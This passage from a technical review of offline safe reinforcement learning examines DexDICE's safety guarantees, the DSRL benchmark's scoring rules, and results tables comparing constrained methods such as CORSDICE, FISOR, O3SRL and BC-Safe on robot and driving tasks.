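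They also trained a wheeled robot on 114 drives that one person steered by joystick, ten of them deliberately fast and ten deliberately careful. DexDICE reached the goal in all ten trials and never came within 65 centimetres of an obstacle. It took 17 seconds on average, compared with 36 seconds for a policy cloned from the careful drives. Ten successful trials are too few to rule out a substantial failure rate.

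### Estimating the support

Ten trajectories cannot contain every safe pair, so DexDICE has to generalise from them. It uses a classifier to compare the safe demonstrations with the log, and scores each pair by the estimated ratio $d^{S}/d^{D}$. A pair counts as safe if its score reaches a threshold, which DexDICE sets so that less than a fraction $\kappa$ of the demonstrated safe pairs score below it. $\kappa$ was 1% on all 38 tasks.

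With all 60 safe delivery trips as demonstrations, the long route and slowing both score 1.67, the short route scores 0.33 and speeding scores 0. The short route scores low because the speeding robots also took it. The short route makes up a seventh of the safe decisions, so it passes at $\kappa = 1\%$. At 20%, the value for the wheeled robot, it would fail, and no policy would satisfy both sets. As with the safety critics, the unsafe trips make a harmless earlier decision look unsafe.

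A small sample may also include no trips on the short route. If the operator picks ten of the 60 safe trips at random, there is a 14% chance of this.

Seo and colleagues prove that the ideal constrained policy never enters the unsafe part of the log, with probability at least $1-\delta$. The argument rests on the fact that a perfect classifier gives a score of zero to any pair that safe behaviour never produces. If the learned classifier's error is small everywhere, all such pairs stay below the threshold. The threshold must be high enough for this, which requires

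$$\kappa > \kappa_0 + \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}},$$

where $n$ is the number of demonstrated safe pairs and $\kappa_0$ is the share of safe behaviour that even a perfect classifier would score low. For ten trajectories of 1,000 steps and $\delta = 0.05$, the square root is 0.0136, so the standard $\kappa$ of 0.01 is too small even if $\kappa_0$ is zero. The formula also treats the pairs as independent draws, although successive steps of a trajectory are closely related. If only the ten trajectories counted as independent, $\kappa$ would have to exceed 0.43.

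The classifier's measured accuracy is also well below what the proof requires. On eleven tasks, its average chance of scoring a safe pair above an unsafe one ranged from 64% to 95%, compared with 50% for guessing. The experiments are therefore better evidence for DexDICE's safety than the theorem is.

The guarantee has another gap, because the cloned policy samples its actions from a normal distribution and can therefore produce any action. Across six tasks, an average of 15% of executed actions lay outside the estimated support, and the figure was 38% for a running robot. Seo and colleagues then added a filter that nudges each proposed action until its score passes the threshold. The filter cut the average to 0.9% but lowered the reward from 0.65 to 0.62.

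### When a safe demonstration is not safe

The theorem assumes that every pair in the safe demonstrations is harmless. Suppose the delivery operator supplies ten "safe" trips, of which eight took the long route, one slowed at the crossing and one sped. Speeding has the lowest score of the four decisions, but it makes up one in twelve of the demonstrated decisions, so a threshold that rejects less than 1% of them must accept it. The threshold then permits everything the high-performing robots did, so DexDICE copies them exactly and speeds on 80% of trips, at eight times the cost limit.

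With 200 safe demonstrations, a single speeding trip would make up less than 1% of the decisions, and the threshold would remove it. Seo and colleagues tested mislabelled demonstrations only at this size and on one task, where DexDICE and a version with a frequency penalty both kept their costs low under moderate corruption. The test provides little evidence about the main experiments' ten-demonstration setting, where one bad example is a tenth of the set.

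In those experiments, even correctly labelled safe trajectories could contain violations, because the limit on their total cost was 20, 40 or 80, depending on the task. The safe support could therefore include costly steps, and a policy could exceed the limit without leaving that support by repeating those steps more often than the demonstrators did. A positive cost limit restricts how often violations happen, which a support constraint cannot do. A support constraint suits rules that forbid an action outright, provided that somebody has checked the demonstrations step by step.

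## How the methods compare on shared tests

Most of the scores quoted so far come from DSRL, but the studies that reported them used different tasks, cost limits and reporting rules. Comparing scores across studies means little, so each comparison below uses scores from a single study.

### What DSRL measures

Liu and colleagues assembled DSRL from 38 tasks in three simulators, with more than 75,000 logged trajectories.

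| Simulator | Tasks | Steps per episode | Cost limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety Gymnasium | 16 navigation tasks for a point robot and a car, 5 moving robots with a speed limit | 500 or 1,000 | 20, 40, 80 |
| Bullet Safety Gym | A ball, a car, a drone and an ant, each running between boundaries or circling | 100 to 500 | 10, 20, 40 |
| MetaDrive | 9 driving tasks, with costs for collisions, speeding and leaving the road | 1,000 | 10, 20, 40 |

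The trajectories for the robot tasks came from seven online algorithms, which learned by trial and error while the cost limit was gradually raised or lowered. Those for the driving tasks came from a rule-based driver whose aggressiveness was varied. A filter then thinned out trajectories wherever many had nearly the same reward and cost.

The filter makes the logs more varied, but it selects trajectories by their outcomes. When outcomes depend partly on chance, the filtered logs may no longer show their true rates. In the brake-fault version of the delivery example, thinning the 40 costly trips to ten would leave ten costly trips and ten good ones, so the short route would appear to fail half the time instead of four times in five.

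Luck also affects outcomes in many navigation tasks because the starting layout is random. Liu and colleagues point out that some logged trajectories combine high reward with low cost only because the robot started with a clear path to its goal. A filter for safe trajectories will therefore partly select for easy layouts.

Scores use two scales. For a policy with average total reward $R_\pi$ and average total cost $C_\pi$,

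$$R_{\text{norm}} = \frac{R_\pi - r_{\min}}{r_{\max}-r_{\min}}, \qquad C_{\text{norm}} = \frac{C_\pi}{\kappa},$$

where $r_{\min}$ and $r_{\max}$ are the lowest and highest total rewards on record for the task and $\kappa$ is the cost limit. A policy counts as safe if its normalised cost is below 1.

The highest recorded reward may come from an unsafe trajectory, so a normalised reward of 1 can be out of reach for any safe policy. On the delivery log, $r_{\min}$ is 4 and $r_{\max}$ is 12. Always taking the long route scores 0, cloning the safe trips scores 0.125, always slowing on the short route scores 0.75, and the best policy within the cost limit scores 0.775. This policy has a normalised cost of exactly 1, which is the limit, so test noise would make it look unsafe about half the time. A method that would otherwise use its whole cost allowance needs to aim slightly below the limit to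 pass reliably.

The standard protocol trains a policy for each of the three cost limits and averages the three normalised costs, so a method can pass while exceeding the strictest limit. In Safety Gymnasium, where the limits are 20, 40 and 80, a robot that ignored the limit and always incurred a cost of 30 would have normalised costs of 1.5, 0.75 and 0.375. The average is 0.875, which is below 1, so the robot would count as safe despite exceeding the strictest limit by half. Any fixed cost up to about 34 would pass.

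A policy that is safe on average may not be comfortably safe in most episodes. Haroon and Fleming pooled test episodes from 15 tasks and estimated that the probability of an episode exceeding the limit is 24% for policies cloned from the safe trajectories and 63% for policies cloned from the whole log.

### Results under four protocols

Kim and colleagues tested CORSDICE, which corrects action ratios into visitation ratios, on all 38 tasks with the standard limits and five training runs per method. BCQ-Lag and BEAR-Lag add a Lagrange multiplier to ordinary critic-based offline methods. The last three columns give average normalised reward and cost.

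| Method | Tasks within the limit, of 38 | Safety Gymnasium | Bullet | Driving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning the whole log | 6 | 0.47 / 2.36 | 0.69 / 1.35 | 0.56 / 1.41 |
| BC-Safe | 30 | 0.35 / 0.68 | 0.49 / 0.84 | 0.45 / 0.18 |
| BCQ-Lag | 6 | 0.56 / 3.15 | 0.75 / 1.78 | 1.33 / 2.43 |
| BEAR-Lag | 19 | 0.47 / 2.94 | 0.02 / 1.56 | 0.01 / 0.14 |
| COptiDICE | 12 | 0.48 / 1.78 | 0.59 / 1.47 | 0.73 / 1.58 |
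| CORSDICE | 38 | 0.40 / 0.71 | 0.54 / 0.77 | 0.62 / 0.85 |

They also ran a stricter test on 26 tasks with three training runs. The limit was 10 for the harder Safety Gymnasium tasks and 5 for the rest. The three methods in the next table all use diffusion models as policies.

| Method | Tasks within the limit, of 26 | Safety Gymnasium | Bullet | Driving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning the whole log | 0 | 0.41 / 11.25 | 0.64 / 11.03 | 0.63 / 5.96 |
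| Cloning safe trajectories | 16 | 0.27 / 1.69 | 0.42 / 1.70 | 0.36 / 0.00 |
| CORSDICE with a diffusion policy | 26 | 0.29 / 0.62 | 0.47 / 0.36 | 0.43 / 0.23 |

Chemingui and colleagues tested O3SRL, which alternates ordinary offline learning with penalty updates, on the eight Bullet tasks. They set the cost limit to 5 and trained each method three times. CAPS switches between several trained policies according to the cost limit. The averages below are calculated from the paper's results for each task.

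| Method | Tasks within the limit, of 8 | Average reward | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| BC-Safe | 1 | 0.46 | 2.03 |
| COptiDICE | 1 | 0.55 | 8.80 |
| CPQ | 5 | 0.30 | 0.83 |
| CAPS | 6 | 0.43 | 0.99 |
| FISOR | 6 | 0.37 | 0.54 |
| O3SRL | 8 | 0.51 | 0.16 |

Haroon and Fleming used 15 Safety Gymnasium tasks, with a limit of 20 for the speed-limited robots and 25 for navigation. They trained each of their main methods five times.

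| Method | Tasks within the limit, of 15 |
|---|---|
| Cloning the whole log | 2 |
| COptiDICE | 2 |
| CPQ | 4 |
| Constrained Decision Transformer | 5 |
| BC-Safe | 12 |
| Certified Safety Curation | 12 |

### Visitation corrections against critics

Brahmanage and Kumar write in their 2026 paper on budget-conditioned reachability that distribution-correction methods like COptiDICE "struggle empirically on recent benchmarks". They cite DSRL, and the figures support this claim for COptiDICE. In DSRL's 2023 results, COptiDICE met the limit on eight of the 29 robot tasks and CPQ met it on eleven. COptiDICE also did worse than CPQ in the two later studies that tested both, although several of CPQ's successes came from policies that earned almost no reward.

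CORSDICE, a distribution correction method published by Kim and colleagues in 2025, combines semi-gradient training with corrected cost estimates. It met the average cost limit on every task, while COptiDICE met it on 12 of 38 in the same study. The comparison does not separate the effects of the two changes, so some of the improvement may come from easier optimisation rather than better cost estimates.

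CORSDICE also beat both critic-based methods, BCQ-Lag and BEAR-Lag, in its main comparison, but these are weak baselines. FISOR, which uses a reachability critic, is a stronger one. In the stricter test, FISOR and the diffusion version of CORSDICE both met the limit on all 26 tasks. CORSDICE earned more reward on the Bullet tasks (0.47 against 0.39) and the driving tasks (0.43 against 0.36), and about the same in Safety Gymnasium (0.29 against 0.30). Kim and colleagues copied FISOR's figures from its original paper instead of rerunning it, so small differences are hard to interpret.

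Other critic-based methods also do well. Brahmanage and Kumar's BCRL met the standard limits on all 28 tasks in their main comparison, with three training runs. CAPS met them on 25 tasks, and CCAC, which gives its policy and critics the cost allowance as an input, met them on 19. Liu and colleagues report that C2IQL, which estimates cost and reward under the same implicit policy, achieved higher reward than their baselines on DSRL while satisfying the constraint at several limits.

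None of the results above compare CORSDICE with O3SRL, BCRL or C2IQL, so they do not establish whether visitation corrections or critics are better. The gap between COptiDICE and CORSDICE, which belong to the same family, is far larger than the gap between CORSDICE and FISOR.

### The reward lost to strict safety

On some tasks, a method can stay within the cost limit without giving up reward. For a simulated running robot with a speed limit, CORSDICE earned a reward of 0.95 at 0.30 times the cost limit, while behavior cloning on the whole dataset earned 0.89 at 2.57 times the limit. But when a point robot had to press buttons, CORSDICE stayed within the limit, at 0.94 times, and earned only 0.22, while BEAR-Lag earned 0.60 at 3.47 times the limit. With a car in place of the point robot, CORSDICE earned 0.09 and BEAR-Lag earned 0.53.

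Running one method at several limits gives a cleaner measure. Chemingui and colleagues did this with O3SRL on four Bullet tasks.

| Cost limit | Rolling ball | Flying drone | Circling ball | Circling drone | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0.53 | 0.38 | 0.76 | 0.65 | 0.58 |
| 20 | 0.26 | 0.38 | 0.69 | 0.53 | 0.47 |
| 5 | 0.25 | 0.32 | 0.62 | 0.49 | 0.42 |

Tightening the cost limit from 40 to 5 lowers the average reward by 0.16, or more than a quarter. The rolling-ball task inflates this figure. At the limit of 40, its three training runs had an average normalised cost of 0.71 and a standard deviation of 1.24. Because costs can't be negative, that much variation around such a low average means that two runs had costs of almost zero and the third had a cost about 2.1 times the limit. Much of the task's extra reward therefore came from a policy that exceeded the limit. On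 the other three tasks, reward falls by an average of 0.12, or about a fifth.

Some methods meet the cost limit by doing almost nothing useful. In the original DSRL results, CPQ had an average cost of 0.06 on the driving tasks and a reward of −0.06, slightly worse than the lowest reward on record. BEAR-Lag was nearly idle on the driving tasks in Kim and colleagues' tests, and CCAC was nearly idle on them in Brahmanage and Kumar's. At a limit of 5, CPQ was safe on five of the eight Bullet tasks, but its rewards on three of those five were 0.03, 0.00 and −0.21.

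Better methods can also earn almost no reward on particular tasks. On a swimming-robot task with a cost limit of 10, Chemingui and colleagues measured rewards of −0.02 for FISOR and 0.05 for O3SRL. CAPS earned 0.38, but its cost was 2.11 times the limit. CORSDICE scored below 0.1 on four of its 38 tasks. On one of them, which involves a car on a circular track, it earned −0.05 while incurring 64% of the allowed cost, so a low reward does not always result from extra caution.

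### How far simple filtering goes

At moderate limits, BC-Safe beats many elaborate methods on safety. In Kim and colleagues' study, it met the limit on 30 of 38 tasks, more than any other method in the table above except CORSDICE. In Haroon and Fleming's study, it met the limit on 12 of 15 tasks, more than the Constrained Decision Transformer, CPQ and COptiDICE combined, even though those three had a cost label on every step. Lowering the Transformer's target cost did not bring it level with BC-Safe. It met the limit on seven tasks when Haroon and Fleming chose its safest target separately for each task.

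The benefit comes from the safety labels, not merely from training on less data. Haroon and Fleming also applied behavior cloning to equally large sets of trajectories selected in other ways. Randomly selected trajectories gave safe policies on one of 15 tasks, those with the highest rewards on none, and those with the lowest rewards on eight. However, the policies cloned from the lowest-reward trajectories were severely unsafe on four of the five speed-limited robots.

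BC-Safe gives up some reward in return. On the 30 tasks where BC-Safe and CORSDICE were both safe, CORSDICE earned more reward on 25, the same on two and less on three. The difference was largest in driving, where BC-Safe averaged 0.45 and CORSDICE averaged 0.62.

Filtering loses its advantage when the limit is tight. With a limit of 5, BC-Safe was safe on only one of the eight Bullet tasks. Five of its seven failures were small, with average costs between 5.75 and 8.1. Its filter keeps every trajectory with a cost up to the limit, so the cloned behaviour starts close to the limit and copying errors can push it over. An extra cost of 3 per episode is 15% of a limit of 20 but 60% of a limit of 5. Filtering at a stricter threshold than the limit would leave a margin but shrink the training set.

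In the stricter test by Kim and colleagues, cloning safe trajectories with a diffusion model met the limit on all nine driving tasks but only seven of the 17 robot tasks. Its driving reward was 0.36, the same as the figure copied for FISOR. Simple filtering is therefore still competitive, even at a tight limit, when the log contains many safe trajectories.

### Why published rankings disagree

Changing only the cost limit can change how the methods rank. FISOR aims for zero violations whatever the limit is, so a strict limit suits it. A looser limit lets other methods incur more cost to earn more reward, which FISOR does not do. COptiDICE, which incurs a substantial cost on many tasks, looks far worse at a limit of 5 than in an average over limits of 10, 20 and 40.

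Training and tuning affect the results nearly as much. Kim and colleagues ran COptiDICE on the same tasks and limits as DSRL's 2023 study, but tuned its settings and trained it for ten times as many steps. Its average cost fell from 2.65 to 1.78, from 2.55 to 1.47 and from 2.77 to 1.58 in the three simulators, and its reward rose in all three. A new method would appear to have a larger lead over COptiDICE if it were compared with the older figures.

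Results differ between studies even for BC-Safe, which has no critic to tune. For the hopping robot, its normalised cost was 0.67 in the DSRL study and 2.11 in Kim and colleagues' tests. For the swimming robot, the figures were 1.07 and 0.31 respectively. The DSRL study therefore classed only the hopping robot's policy as safe, while Kim and colleagues classed only the swimming robot's policy as safe.

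Readers can miss the same kind of variation when a paper copies its figures from another. Kim and colleagues took their FISOR results from the FISOR paper, where the method met a cost limit of 5 with both the rolling ball and the flying drone. When Chemingui and colleagues ran FISOR at the same limit, its costs were 1.28 and 2.52 times the limit. In their further tests on two circular navigation tasks, its costs were 15 and 18 times a limit of 10.

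Researchers can try policies in the simulator before deciding which results to report. Kim and colleagues searched over the coefficient $\alpha$ and reported the safe agent with the highest return, or the least unsafe agent if none was safe. All the methods had the same tuning budget, so this selection need not favour CORSDICE, but it makes the reported policies look safer than an operator could expect without test runs.

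Suppose that five settings all have a true cost 10% above the limit, and that independent test errors have a standard deviation of 0.2 on the normalised scale. Each setting then has a 31% chance of appearing safe, and the chance that at least one does is

$$1 - 0.69^5 \approx 84\%.$$

Ten of CORSDICE's 38 average costs lie between 0.9 and 1. Some clustering below the limit is natural for a method designed to use its whole cost allowance, but selecting policies would produce the same pattern. Testing the selected policies on new episodes would help distinguish between these explanations.

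O3SRL's perfect record also depends on its settings. With the flying drone, its standard version had an average cost of 0.68. The cost rose to 1.95 with evenly spaced candidate penalties. It rose to 1.10 with one gradient step between penalty updates instead of ten, and to 3.72 with 100. An operator with only a log could not have directly checked which of these versions was safe.

Averages can hide failures both across tasks and across training runs. CPQ's average cost over the eight Bullet tasks was 0.83, below the limit of 1, but it exceeded the limit on three of them. CAPS averaged 0.99 despite a cost of 5.70 on one task. Counting safe tasks avoids this problem, but an average over training runs can still hide a dangerous policy. O3SRL's cost with the flying drone averaged 0.68 over three runs, with a standard deviation of 1.18, so two runs must have had almost no cost and the third about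 twice the limit. With six runs, the average was 0.74, still below 1.

The data can also differ, because DSRL includes filters that change its logs. One removes the higher-reward half of the low-cost trajectories to create a "tempting" dataset. Another relabels up to 10% of the high-cost trajectories as low-cost and high-reward, to imitate faulty or lucky records. In Safety Gymnasium, CPQ's reward fell sharply and its cost rose as the number of these outliers increased. When Liu and colleagues reduced the amount of data, the Constrained Decision Transformer was robust, while BCQ-Lag and CPQ were more sensitive. A ranking on the full logs may therefore not hold for an operator whose records are sparse or unreliable.

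### How the mechanisms differ

The table includes MoViL, which shrinks a set of states estimated to be safe, and DexDICE, which learns from two sets of demonstrations. The guarantees apply to idealised versions of the methods.

| Method | What it removes or reweights | Source of pessimism | Labels needed | Guarantee | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BC-Safe | Removes trajectories over the limit | None beyond the filter | Safe or unsafe, for every trajectory | None for the policy | Copies mediocre behaviour and overshoots tight limits |
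| Certified Safety Curation | Removes trajectories with low safety scores | A test before it accepts a selection | Clip comparisons and 200 yes-or-no labels | Limits the chance of certifying a selection with too many unsafe trajectories | Issues no certificate, or the clone exceeds the limit |
| CPQ | Ignores future reward after actions over the limit | Raised costs for unfamiliar actions | Reward and cost at every step | Estimated cost within the limit if every state has an acceptable action | False alarms leave it idle or unsafe |
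| FISOR | Favours safe, rewarding actions, or the least harmful ones in infeasible states | Worst violation ahead, under mostly careful logged actions | Reward and violations at every step | No violations from feasible states, with exact values and no chance events | Rejects useful states where careful actions are rare |
| BCRL | Excludes actions that exceed the remaining allowance | Estimates of the lowest achievable cost that remain too high | Reward and cost at every step | Expected discounted cost within the limit if cost values are exact | Excludes useful routes when careful actions are rare |
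| C2IQL | Reweights logged actions by penalised value | Cost under the implicit policy that earns the reward | Reward and cost at every step | Reward and cost estimates describe one policy | Errors in reconstructing undiscounted cost |
| COptiDICE | Reweights state-action pairs by visitation ratio | Penalty for leaving the data, and an upper bound on cost | Reward and cost at every step | Best penalised solution within the data if the ratios are exact | Exceeds the limit on large continuous tasks |
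| CORSDICE | Reweights actions for cloning and visits for cost estimates | Penalty for departing from logged actions | Reward and cost at every step | Correct discounted cost if the ratios are exact | Little safety margin, and late costs count too little |
| O3SRL | Changes the reward of every transition | The underlying offline learner and the cost penalty | Reward and cost at every step | Near-optimal average policy if the learner and value estimates are accurate | Penalty range too low, or an unsafe final policy |
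| MoViL | Removes states from the safe set and low-reward trajectories from cloning | Repeated exclusion and a strict check on actions | Reward and cost at every step | Recovers a safe region if classification errors are small and outcomes are deterministic | Wrong exclusions spread to earlier states |
| DexDICE | Reweights the log towards good performance inside the safe support | Exclusion of pairs unlike the safe demonstrations | Safe and high-performing demonstrations | Avoids the unsafe part of the log if the classifier is accurate | Accepts unsafe actions from mislabelled demonstrations |
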